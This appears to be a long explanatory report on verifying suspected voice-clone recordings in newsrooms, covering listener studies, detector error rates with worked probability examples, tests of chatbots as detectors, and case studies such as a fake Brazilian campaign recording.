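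Farid's remark about going blind was about what people can see and hear unaided. He was more confident about full investigations. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026), which reprints a long passage from the profile, describes him telling students that he could still solve almost any case, but that each one took time. He put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and said, "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." By his account, then, an expert can usually find the answer, but often too late to stop the fake from spreading.

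In *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, an interview in Scientific American, Farid explained how his company, GetReal, detects fakes. GetReal sells detection tools, so it gains from public concern about fakes. Its staff look for traces that many generators leave and that should survive compression and resizing, then build a method to measure each one. In court, he can then point to a particular trace, where a conventional detector would give him only a score. He thinks the hardest part is keeping false alarms rare, because people ignore a tool that keeps raising them, as they ignore car alarms.

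Farid also expects defenders to beat fake live calls sooner than fake files. In a live call, the forger has to generate the voice and face as the conversation happens, while detection software can wait a few seconds to collect more evidence. With a file, such as the minister's clip, a forger can work all day before releasing it.

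## What can an editor conclude from listening, or from a detector's score?

An editor who plays the minister's clip forms an opinion before running any software. Listeners, like detectors, miss some fakes and mistake some real recordings for fakes, and several experiments have measured how often.

### How well people tell clones from real speech

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time correctly labelled 73% of the fakes and 68% of the genuine clips. Those who heard a genuine and a synthetic version of the same sentence picked out the fake 86% of the time, but a newsroom has no genuine recording of the disputed sentence. Replaying a clip or taking longer over it made no difference. Listeners mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether they were right or wrong. All the fakes came from VITS, which was already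 an old generator.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service behind the Biden calls. When 304 listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same person, they judged the two to be one person about 80% of the time. They made that mistake with two real people who sounded alike a median of 11% of the time. Another 300 listeners labelled single clips as real or AI-generated, and got 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones right. An editor who thinks a clip sounds exactly like the minister therefore has little evidence about whether it is a clone.

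Listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% on sentences read from a script and 77% on unscripted answers. Many listeners said they relied on background noise, but its average level had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The largest experiment so far is an online game described by Müller and Choong (2026) in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about genuine clips and fakes from 138 generators. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. Harder material may explain part of the fall, because the genuine clips now included celebrity recordings collected online. Players caught 61.3%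 of the fakes from commercial services, the lowest share for any type of generator.

### Familiarity, practice and expertise

A political reporter who has listened to a minister for years may be no better than a stranger at spotting a clone of the minister's voice. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) cloned four well-known newsreaders from NBC and the BBC. Thirty people listened to about 15 seconds of each real voice and then judged short clips. They recognised 70% of the real clips and 63% of the clones, no better than listeners in the other studies. Gohsen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which listeners who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

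In a 2024 brain-imaging study, *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, listeners who had learned to recognise four speakers still partly accepted deepfakes of them. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests, however, that a clone might not convince the speaker's partner or close friend, though its listeners didn't know the speakers. The minister's press secretary might notice something that a reporter misses, but also has a reason to call the clip a fake.

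Practice makes listeners slightly better at spotting fakes. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half their listeners before the test, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by 3.8 percentage points. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, were 67% accurate in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up.

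Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people 12 minutes of labelled human and cloned speech (*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*). Afterwards, their brains responded differently to the two, but they were not significantly better at telling them apart. Their bias towards one answer did change. Two-thirds of the training recordings were AI-made, which the researchers suggest may have made people readier to answer "AI". A newsroom course that plays mostly fakes could have the same effect and lead reporters to reject genuine recordings.

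Forensic voice examiners compare recordings for the courts. Only three people in the Czech Republic do this work routinely, and *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two of them. They listened to fully synthetic recordings without their usual tools. In English, they caught 94% of the sentences from an older generator, YourTTS, but only 65% from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. In Czech, their working language, they caught 84% and 63% respectively.

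The two examiners in the Czech test made opposite errors. One accepted all 16 sentences from genuine recordings but caught only four of 16 from wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings. The other caught all 16 synthetic sentences but accepted only five of the genuine ones. An editor's answer could therefore have depended on which examiner they consulted.

One examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual casework software, which compares a disputed recording with a genuine one of the supposed speaker. It returns a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one speaker than two. The four genuine recordings had ratios between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings had ratios of 32.7 and 14.9. The examiner flagged neither, despite knowing that some recordings were synthetic.

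Voice-comparison software considers only two possibilities, the same person or a different person, so a good clone registers as the same person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that where cloning is plausible, anyone interpreting voice evidence should consider it as a third explanation. If an expert reports that the voice "matches" the minister's, the editor should ask whether the expert also tested for synthesis.

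### What a flag means when most clips are genuine

A detector addresses the question that voice comparison leaves out, but its error rates alone don't give the probability that a clip is fake. Suppose that 1,000 clips like the minister's reach the desk and that 200 of them are fake. That share is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true one. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips.

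| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fake clips | 180 | 20 |
| 800 genuine clips | 80 | 720 |
| Share that is fake | 180 of 260 (69%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |

If a detector classifies 90% of both genuine and fake clips correctly, it would flag about 80 of 800 genuine clips and 180 of 200 fakes, so nearly a third of the flagged clips would be genuine. A reporter who writes that a "90% accurate" tool found a clip to be fake, and lets readers take that as a 90% chance that it is fake, has overstated the evidence.

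Now suppose the forger uses a new generator and a poor recording, and the detector catches only 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine clips. Out of 200 fakes and 800 genuine clips, it flags 120 fakes and 160 genuine clips, so a flagged clip is 43% likely to be fake. It passes 80 fakes and 640 genuine clips, so a passed clip is 11% likely to be fake. The product's screen could look the same as in the earlier case.

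The calculation is shorter with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of fakes caught ÷ false alarm rate)

For the good detector, the likelihood ratio for "fake" against "genuine" is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. Multiplying by it brings the odds that the clip is fake to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. After a pass, the multiplier is the miss rate divided by the share of genuine clips passed, here 10 ÷ 90.

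Real products often make one kind of error much more than the other, so a flag and a pass from the same product differ in strength as evidence. In the Podonos comparison, Hive's detector missed 30.5% of fakes but flagged only 2.4% of genuine clips. If 20% of clips were fake, a clip it flagged would be 88% likely to be fake. Reality Defender's detector missed only 3.6% of fakes but flagged 53.7% of genuine clips. With the same share of fakes, a clip it flagged would be only 31% likely to be fake, and a clip it passed would be 2% likely. Error rates would probably be higher on a leaked call.

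The same calculation applies to human listeners. With the error rates that Barrington and colleagues measured, a listener's judgment of "fake" raises the probability that a recording is fake from 20% to 32%, and a judgment of "real" lowers it to 13%.

### Choosing the starting probability

The editor usually knows something about where a clip came from. The table shows how much this matters for the example detector, both at its best and with the new generator and poor recording. The three starting probabilities are invented.

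| What the editor knows | Chance of a fake before the test | Good conditions: flagged / passed | Poor conditions: flagged / passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known contributor made the recording and describes how | 2% | 16% / 0.2% | 6% / 1% |
| Nothing beyond the usual run of clips | 20% | 69% / 3% | 43% / 11% |
| A new account with a record of posting fakes sent it | 50% | 90% / 10% | 75% / 33% |

If the known contributor's recording is flagged as fake, that is most likely a false alarm, even in good conditions. If the suspicious account's clip passes in poor conditions, there is still a one-in-three chance that it is fake.

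A denial from the minister's office is only weak evidence that a clip is fake, because the office would probably deny a genuine clip too. If ministers denied 95% of fakes and 80% of genuine embarrassing recordings, a denial would raise the probability of a fake only from 20% to 23%. Without a denial, it would fall to 6%. A specific denial deserves more weight than a general one, because the editor can check a claim that the minister was on a flight at the time.

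Each piece of evidence should count only once. If a reader sent the clip in because a free detector had flagged it, running the same detector again adds no new evidence. The editor should also settle on the starting probability that the clip is fake before looking at the score, because a warning can easily make the source seem suspicious.

People can also spend less time checking a recording when they are told that its source is trustworthy. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic passages in 20 clips. Some saw a label stating that the audio came from a trusted origin. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, but people who saw it spent about 32 seconds less on each clip. All the listeners did worse than chance on wholly synthetic clips, perhaps because these contained no genuine speech for comparison.

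### When two detectors agree

An editor who gets a flag from one detector will often try another. If both detectors in the example catch 90% of fakes with 10% false alarms, and their errors are independent, both will flag 162 of the 200 fakes but only 8 of the 800 genuine clips. A clip with two flags is then 95% likely to be fake. If the detectors make exactly the same errors, the probability stays at 69%, the same as with one flag. If they share half their errors, the probability is 81%.

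Detectors trained on the same data are likely to share many errors. Many research detectors were trained on the ASVspoof collections, and many use the same pre-trained speech models. Two detectors that both treat a short opening silence as a sign of fakery, for example, will both flag a genuine clip that somebody has trimmed at the start. All eight public detectors in *VoxENES 2026* did badly on the voice converter Seed-VC, so agreement among them that such a clip was genuine would have been very weak evidence.

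The three detectors that Staněk and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 relied on different sounds, so sharing training data doesn't make all errors the same. But even detectors with nothing in common can fail together if a phone line has removed the traces they all need. Agreement is therefore most informative when the tools come from different developers, use different training data and rely on different features of the audio.

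If two such detectors with independent errors disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the probability of a fake returns to 20%. Under the poor conditions, even two independent flags give only 69%, no more than one flag gives in good conditions. An editor can't get this probability by counting votes, so three flags from five free tools don't mean a 60% chance of a fake.

People and software may complement each other better than two similar detectors do. Mai and colleagues found that detectors trained on other datasets did worse than chance on their clips, with an AUC of 0.25, while individual listeners scored about 0.74. Averaging the listeners' scores for each clip raised this to about 0.95, so asking a dozen colleagues separately should be better than asking one. But Müller and Choong found that people and software share some weaknesses. Generators built on language models were the hardest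 type for their detector, which was 83.7% accurate on them, and the second hardest for their human players.

### What the tool's wording means

Most detection tools show a percentage such as "85% human", and others give only a yes or no, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). A yes or no doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. A percentage may be a raw score, the share of the recording that the tool flagged, or a probability. Even a probability depends on an assumed share of fakes. If a vendor calibrated its product on a test set that was half fake, a reading of "90% fake" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At a desk where 20% of clips are fake, the same reading means a 69% probability that the clip is fake.

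An "inconclusive" result should leave the editor's earlier estimate of the chance of a fake roughly unchanged. It doesn't mean the chance is 50%. Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting this result whenever nobody has validated the detector on recordings like the one in dispute, in the same language and with similar length, noise and compression. If a laboratory can make genuine and synthetic recordings under similar conditions, they advise testing the detector on those before reporting a score. That would take longer than the hour the editor has, but a newsroom could do it in advance for the politicians it covers most.

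There is some evidence that letting examiners decline to answer would prevent errors. The two forensic examiners had to label every sentence "genuine" or "synthetic". In the Czech test they made 46 errors, 44 of them with low certainty and none with high certainty. If they could have declined when unsure, they would have made almost no errors, but they would also have lost the correct answers they were unsure about.

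"No sign of manipulation" is the phrase most likely to mislead readers, because it sounds like "authentic". It means only that the tool did not find the traces it looks for. In one collection, Neural Defend's product caught only 4% of the fakes in which less than 10% of the speech was fake, and it raised no false alarms. If a dispute is over a few words and the clip has a 20% chance of being fake before the test, a pass from that product lowers the chance only to 19%. A clip that passes could also be a human mimic or a real recording presented out of context. A newsroom could report that the tool found no evidence of synthetic speech, then explain what the tool can't detect.

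### Asking a chatbot

An editor without a specialist detector may upload the clip to a general AI assistant and ask if it is real. In *SEAR* (September 2026), Wan, Qin and colleagues tested six models that accept audio, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5, without training them for the task. They used clips from ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 and scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which gives the real and fake classes equal weight and is 100% if every verdict is correct.

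Gemini had the best score on every set, between 45% and 52%. About nine in ten of these clips are fake, so a program that labelled every clip fake would score about 47%. GPT-Audio scored between 13% and 15%, so it must have labelled most of the fakes as real.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models which of four measurable features most strongly suggested that a clip was fake. The models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the wording of the models' explanations for their verdicts closely resembled that of reference explanations based on real measurements, with similarity scores of 83% to 85% for all six models. An editor would therefore see a fluent forensic report whether or not the model had identified the right feature.

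Giving a model proper measurements helps only partly. The researchers connected an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to a program that measures 35 acoustic features and compares them with genuine speech. Its EER fell from 36.3% to 24.5% on the 2019 clips, but only from 36.4% to 33.5% on the 2021 clips, which had passed through phone and internet-call systems. When they gave it measurements from a different recording, its EER on a sample of the 2019 clips rose by 30 percentage points, so it evidently relied on whatever measurements it received.

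A more detailed prompt may not help either. In *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), two general audio models that hadn't been trained to detect fakes averaged about 50% accuracy with one prompt and 44.5% with a more descriptive one. Both improved substantially after training on labelled fakes, so the poor results came from using general models without training them for the task.

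Chatbots can also be wrong about whether a story is true. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. A chatbot's answer about the minister's clip could therefore combine a guess about the sound with an error about the news. Stronger models are now available and might do better, but an editor shouldn't assume so without first testing one on recordings whose origin the newsroom already knows.

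## How do newsrooms check a recording, and what gives way near a deadline?

Listening, detectors and chatbots all rely on the sound of a clip. To learn whether the minister discussed a bribe, the editor also has to find out who made the recording, where, and who else was there. GIJN passes on experts' advice to start with traditional methods, such as interviewing sources, and treats detection tools as useful for leads or as supporting evidence. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes a newsroom check that covers the first post and the accounts that copied it, the source, any metadata, and independent information about the events.

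GIJN's list of steps has no timings. How long a step takes depends mostly on whether somebody outside the newsroom has to answer.

| Step | What it can add | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first post | Which account released the clip and which accounts spread it | The poster, by deleting it |
| Get the original file | Sound detail and metadata that apps remove | The source |
| Question the source | Who recorded the clip, how and why | The source |
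| Call the people recorded | A confirmation, or a denial with facts to check | The minister's office and other witnesses |
| Test the content | Whether names, dates and events fit | Whoever holds the diaries and records |
| Compare the voice and room | Signs that a mimic or a clone is speaking | Nobody, if the archive has good samples |
| Run detectors | Signs of synthetic speech | Nobody, if the newsroom has access |
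| Ask a forensic specialist | An interpretation of doubtful results | The specialist |

An editor with an hour should start by making the calls and requesting the original file, because those involve waiting, and do the other work meanwhile. If tracing the recording, making the calls, checking the content and checking the sound each take half an hour of work, one reporter needs two hours, but four can finish in 30 minutes.

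### Tracing the clip to a person

During Brazil's 2026 election campaign, an anonymous recording spread in which a man claimed to be a campaign coordinator for the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro. He said Bolsonaro had promised at a meeting to privatise everything, abolish the Bolsa Família welfare benefit and halve pensions. Accounts that supported the rival Workers' Party posted the recording on 19 October. Four days later Projeto Comprova, a group of Brazilian newsrooms that check claims together, reported that it was false in *É falso áudio de suposto membro da equipe de Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). By then the post had 298,000 likes.

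The journalists asked the person who had posted the recording where it came from and got no answer. Someone who leaks a genuine recording may be too frightened to reply, so silence doesn't prove the recording is fake. But without an account of how it was made, the newsroom lacks the best starting point for every later step.

A newsroom can learn a lot about a recording by finding where it was first posted. GIJN reported that analysts traced a fake video of a Ukrainian general denouncing President Volodymyr Zelensky to a Telegram channel that claims to share humorous content. Registration records can show who set up a website. But Olga Yurkova, a founder of the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake.org, told GIJN that finding the person who made or paid for a fake may require the police or cybersecurity specialists.

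Newsrooms can gain time to check a clip by hearing about it early. Editors told GIJN that a public tip line, such as a dedicated WhatsApp number, works as a warning system. In an earlier Brazilian election, 24 media organisations in the Comprova project published the same number and shared the results.

Newsrooms often cannot get the original file. Analysts at WITNESS received an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which the former Bolivian president Evo Morales planned to disrupt an election, but their file was a recording of the audio playing on another device (Wojciak and Anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*). Detectors often fail on such copies.

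A source who recorded the minister should also have the minutes before and after the excerpt. A forger could fake those too, but would have to invent a longer conversation, with more names, dates and events for a reporter to check. If the source won't share more than the two damning minutes, the editor should ask why.

Editors also can't rely on a source's identity just because it seems plausible. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, under the names of seven invented reporters. These were written articles, but an invented person can offer an editor a recording just as easily. A video call, a mutual acquaintance or an earlier story under the same name would make the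 deception harder.

### Calling the people on the recording

Comprova's reporters asked Bolsonaro's campaign about the recording, but it had not replied when they published. They also contacted ACM Neto, a politician from another party who the speaker said was at the meeting. Neto said that the meeting never took place and that he did not recognise the voice. Calling a third person is worthwhile because they may have less reason than the target to lie. But as a politician, Neto might also have wanted to deny an embarrassing meeting even if it had happened.

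Even a flat denial from the speaker can be false. *TRIED* (Anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake, after which WITNESS's experts confirmed that it was authentic. Reporters can ask people who attended a public speech, but if the minister was alone in a car with one businessman, the only other witness may be the person accused of paying the bribe.

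The editor should therefore ask about facts that somebody else can confirm, such as where the minister was that day, who was present, and whether the minister has ever spoken to the other person on the recording. The editor should also call a number the newsroom already has, because one that arrived with the clip may belong to the forger.

The UK's Electoral Commission is developing an AI system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of their posting, according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). Some candidates may soon know about a fake before a reporter calls, which would help them answer a newsroom faster. But the system is unfinished, and its three-hour target is three times as long as the editor has. An alert would also make it easier for a candidate to prepare a convincing denial of a genuine recording.

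### Testing the words

Comprova compared the recording with Bolsonaro's public statements. On 14 October he had promised to keep the Bolsa Família, and on 8 October he had promised pensioners increases above inflation. These promises are fairly weak evidence that the recording was fake, because leaks make news when they contradict public promises. Other parts of the recording resembled his real positions. In February he had told businesspeople that he would privatise 95% of what could be privatised, and in May he had said that the postal service should be sold. This partial match is weak evidence that the recording was authentic, because a forger can borrow real positions to make invented ones easier to believe.

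The man in the recording also spoke of agreements with the United States to exploit Brazil's rare earths and niobium, a metal used in steel. Comprova's reporters pointed out that this would make sense only if Bolsonaro had already won the election. Compression doesn't remove errors of this kind, and a reporter who knows the subject can find them without equipment.

Reporters can also check a recording against the speaker's diary. If the minister's clip refers back to a vote held on Tuesday, the conversation happened after the vote, and the newsroom can look for a gap in the minister's engagements when it could have taken place. A clip that mentions no dates, places or other people gives the reporter nothing to check. An eight-second excerpt may contain no such details, which helps a forger.

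Newsrooms can also check the language in a recording. StopFake played a crude imitation of Joe Biden to several native speakers of American English, who immediately noticed a wrong vowel in "patriot", GIJN reported. Arab journalists doubted the recording that Israel released after the al-Ahli Hospital explosion because of the speakers' dialect, syntax and accents. Wojciak and Anlen describe a case, supposedly involving Morales, in which a native Spanish linguist identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm a recording as authentic. Listening for wrong vowels is becoming less useful as generators improve, and a forger who clones a native speaker and writes good dialogue would pass that test. Knowledge of how a particular politician builds sentences should stay useful for longer.

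### Comparing voices and running tools

Comprova had no known voice to compare its recording with, because nobody knew who the supposed coordinator was. When a clip has a named speaker, analysts can compare it with verified samples of that person's voice. Georgian fact-checkers asked WITNESS whether AI had produced a leaked call in which the cleric Dorote Yurashvili seemed to withdraw support for protesters, and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. A detector can answer only the first question.

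An ordinary voice comparison has trouble with clones because they can match the target's voice. In a case about the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team in WITNESS's network generated its own AI version of his voice and compared it with the disputed recording. In principle, this lets an analyst judge whether the clip more closely resembles Claure or his clone. Wojciak and Anlen note that the method requires advanced expertise and samples of authentic speech. It also depends on the choice of generator, since the forger may have used a different one.

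Even basic voice comparison fails when a person has said little in public. WITNESS's network ran into this problem in a case about a local journalist in Venezuela. A town councillor may have no speeches online, while a national minister has hours of them. Comparing the room's acoustics is harder still, because the newsroom needs another recording from the same place, and a forger can imitate an echo.

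Detectors are quick, but they can give conflicting answers. Anlen and Wojciak describe journalists in Mexico who tested an original photograph and a deepfake with several public detectors. The tools gave conflicting results, and one labelled the original as manipulated. WITNESS's experts, using better tools, concluded that the deepfake was manipulated. Images are a different technical problem from voices, but a reporter with three contradictory scores for the minister's clip is in the same position. Many fact-checkers told WITNESS that they had difficulty interpreting even a single confidence score.

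ElevenLabs offers a classifier that recognises only audio from its own generator. It found a very high likelihood that the fake Biden call had come from ElevenLabs, and the man who made the call later confirmed this to NBC News. A positive result from such a tool is much stronger evidence than a negative one, which rules out only that company's generator. General chatbots are less reliable. Ahmed reports that in tests run between February and August 2026 by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

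Before uploading a recording to a detection tool, the editor should find out whether the tool stores it. A leaked recording can identify the person who made it, and a free website may keep a copy. Anlen and Wojciak list unclear policies on storage and deletion among the reasons people avoid detection tools. A newsroom can settle this in advance by choosing a tool that deletes files or runs on the newsroom's own computers.

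### Publishing, holding or reporting a dispute

At the end of the hour, the editor may have only a source who hasn't replied, a general denial and an inconclusive score. Editors then usually hold the story if few people have heard the clip, because an article would give it a larger audience. GIJN suggests watching how quickly a clip spreads and who is sharing it to decide which ones to debunk prominently. By that test, the minister's clip may already be too widespread to ignore.

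A report on a disputed recording should tell the audience that the recording exists, who denies it, and what the newsroom has and hasn't confirmed. The experts GIJN interviewed favour a "truth sandwich", in which the article opens with verified information. If a candidate has spoken about the same subject in an authentic clip, that clip should dominate the top of the story and even the headline. This works well for a probable fake, but if the recording may be genuine, it would put the speaker's official line in the headline and push the evidence against it further down. Editors should therefore use the technique only after the checks point towards a fake.

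A neutral account of a dispute repeats a possible lie. It also helps a politician who denies a genuine recording, because "minister says clip is fake" leaves the matter open. The account is more useful if it names the evidence that would settle the question, such as the minister's diary for the day or the missing part of the recording, and if the newsroom keeps looking for that evidence afterwards.

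Coding Rights' *Disassembling the Machine*, a 2026 guide for Brazilian campaigners with a ten-step verification protocol, advises communicators to stop for 20 minutes before writing a response to an attack, arguing that haste helps the attacker. A newsroom with an hour until deadline can't always wait that long, but it can bar anyone from writing the headline until reporters have made their calls, which serves much the same purpose.

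Craig Silverman, a ProPublica journalist who edited a standard handbook on verification, told GIJN in 2022 that elections were probably most vulnerable in the last 48 hours, when campaigns and journalists would have little time to rebut a fake. In Slovakia, forgers released the fake clip of an opposition leader just before a legally required two-day silence on campaigning. The silence also limited what the media could publish about the clip, however quickly they checked it.

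### What journalists do when time runs out

Researchers have watched journalists work through this kind of problem in a game. *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, a study by Saniat Sohrawardi, Matthew Wright and Kelly Wu of the Rochester Institute of Technology and Andrea Hickerson of the University of Mississippi, borrows its format from *Dungeons & Dragons*. A game master describes a situation, the player chooses an action, and the game master explains the consequences.

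In 2020, radio reporter Scott Morgan was the first journalist to try an early version of the simulation, which he described in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played an editor at a large news agency. A tweet from Elon Musk, with a video attached, announced that he was stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan first confirmed that the tweet came from Musk's real account. He could not reach Musk or Tesla's front office, and an acquaintance at the company knew nothing about the announcement. The supposed successor's account had posted only one tweet. The announcement got 3,000 views in 15 minutes, while buttons on the screen let Morgan publish it as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing.

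Morgan tweeted that the news was unverified instead of publishing a story. Musk's account then announced that hackers had taken it over, and Tesla's shares fell 5%. Morgan still had no one at Tesla to confirm anything, but he eventually agreed to publish an article about the hack. His guess was right, but he wasn't happy about it. His first check, on the account, had misled him because the account was genuine but its owner had lost control of it. A recording sent from a minister's real phone number could mislead a newsroom in the same way.

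In the full study, 24 US journalists chose how to verify videos in invented breaking-news situations. They could use DeFake, a detection tool the researchers had built for journalists. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), they turned first to traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and tended to try the tool after they ran into a barrier, such as a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political effect.

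A few of them relied too much on the tool, especially when its result matched their initial impression. This involves both automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The Rochester researchers later ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh and describe both biases as prevalent. Time pressure, the importance of the story and an explicit suspicion about the video all influenced how people used the tool.

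It is sometimes reasonable to stop checking a recording once a detector agrees with a reporter's first impression. Suppose the reporter's impression is right 65% of the time and the detector 90% of the time, on fakes and genuine clips alike, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on 62% of clips and be wrong on about 6% of those. If the recording is poor and the detector is right only 70% of the time, they will agree on 56% of clips and be wrong on about 19% of those.

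The reporter's errors and the detector's are also probably not independent. Bad sound can make a reporter suspicious and raise a detector's score, so both may be wrong for the same reason. A reporter who questions the detector only when it disagrees with them will also look for errors in only one direction. If they already think the minister is corrupt, they will accept a "real" verdict but run the clip through a second tool after a "fake" one.

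Near a deadline, reporters tend to use a detector instead of talking to somebody who knows about the recording, because the conversation takes longer. But a detector can't tell the editor who was in the room, as a source can. Sohrawardi argues that reporters could verify any piece of information from its context without detection tools, though it would take longer. That seems too optimistic for an anonymous clip whose only witnesses won't talk.

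Replaying the clip more may not help much, since it didn't help the listeners Mai and colleagues tested. A reporter with ten minutes left should probably make another phone call instead.

The game has limits as evidence about recordings. All its scenarios used video, which lets a reporter check lips, lighting and places. The researchers tested their own tool, although they advised caution about releasing such tools until journalists better understand the limitations. Players also expected tricks. Morgan admitted that it was easier to be suspicious in a game built to deceive him, whereas newsrooms encounter fakes among a much larger amount of genuine material. Only 24 people played, and "a few" of them over-relied on the tool, which is too small a sample and too vague a count to estimate how common over-reliance would be across a whole newsroom.

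Nobody appears to have tested how a detector affects journalists' decisions by giving them genuine and fake audio with a real deadline, letting only half of them use a detector, and counting both the fakes they publish and the genuine recordings they drop. The nearest figure describes only what news organisations put out. Traditional and news media distribute less than 1% of deepfakes, according to a report by the company IdentifAI that Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* cites. That fits the idea that newsroom checks work, but news outlets would account for a small share in any case because anybody can post on social media. The figure also leaves out genuine recordings that editors were too cautious to use.

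### Asking for help at speed

Journalists who can't judge a recording often want a specialist's help. In *Truth-Seeking as Collaborative Work*, a University of Washington dissertation, Haughey (2025) used interviews, ethnography and direct participation to study what happens when they seek it under deadline. Reporters who covered online misinformation wanted faster access to academic researchers. The same ethical, logistical and structural difficulties recurred in 30 collaborations between journalists and researchers around the 2020 US election. Haughey concludes that access to experts is uneven and tends to fail when reporters need it immediately, especially for those with few resources.

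For the 2024 presidential election, a shared online helpdesk brought together 437 journalists and 96 experts from election charities, universities, law, advocacy groups and election-security companies. Unlike a private call, a shared channel lets many reporters read the same answer. Haughey found that deliberate design could reduce the earlier difficulties, but that the helpdesk needed continuous coordination and care. An expert there might have told a reporter whether a minister could legally award the contract mentioned in a clip, which is part of testing the content, but not whether the minister's voice was a clone, because the helpdesk wasn't a forensic service.

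Haughey opens with a leak that shows an institution can confirm a document quickly if it chooses to. *Politico* published a draft US Supreme Court opinion on abortion on the evening of 2 May 2022, and the Court confirmed the next day that it was genuine. Fact-checkers took more than a week to debunk some of the false claims about it. The minister's office has much more to gain by denying a phone call than a court has by denying a document that dozens of people may have seen.

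The best-known forensic service open to journalists is WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which started in March 2023. It sends suspicious clips to experts in audio, video, images or local context, then explains their findings in plain language. According to GIJN, it had about 40 experts in 15 teams in early 2024 and had analysed dozens of clips in its pilot year. Newsrooms apply with a form, and capacity is limited. Shirin Anlen told GIJN that the force was less likely to take requests from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*, which have their own investigative resources.

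WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force publishes no turnaround time, and *Our Work on AI* promises only "timely and in-depth analysis". An editor with an hour left therefore can't count on a reply before publication, though the analysis can still determine what the newsroom writes the next day.

The experts also can't always answer, and some declined cases in which the quality was too low for a reliable result. Recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela were so poor that the analysis was inconclusive. The detectors failed on a suspected walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech they were trained on. Loud music hid the evidence in a clip that supposedly featured the president of Georgia, as did overlapping voices in a call between an Indian politician and a YouTube personality. A clip supposedly of Russia's president,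 with one speaker and no background noise, was easier to analyze.

Language is a further obstacle. Experts said their tools were less accurate because the training data lacked Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, and that when they didn't know the language, they had to rely on the tools' results alone. A person who can't follow the words can't notice that the tool is wrong, which removes much of the reason for asking a person. WITNESS's *News and Events* reports that the organization launched its first regional force in Brazil in September 2026, before the country's October election, and developed it with Brazilian fact-checkers. A local force should reduce the language problem, though WITNESS has yet to show by how much.

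Proving that a recording is genuine takes longer than proving it fake. An analyst who finds traces of a generator can point to them, but one who finds none still has to consider a mimic, a splice and an unfamiliar generator. Wojciak and Anlen say that such cases need deeper technical work and knowledge of the local context. Near a deadline, a newsroom may have time to debunk a fake but not to prove that a recording is genuine, which leaves the minister's denial unchallenged.

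### Large desks and small newsrooms

A large verification desk can put several people on a clip at once, pay for good detectors and call a specialist who already knows its reporters. A local newspaper may have one person to do all of this while also writing the rest of the day's news. Such a paper can afford only free detectors, which are mostly much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

Verification tools can be hard to use as well as expensive. Anlen and Wojciak describe a fact-checker who could not use a voice recognition tool because it required programming in Python. Other tools need a fast internet connection or check for the output of only one kind of generator. Some free or cheap services raise their prices once many people depend on them, which is especially hard on small newsrooms that use them routinely. Paid tools aren't always reliable. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that when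 a tool fails to help, they drop it and don't return, so they may miss later versions that work.

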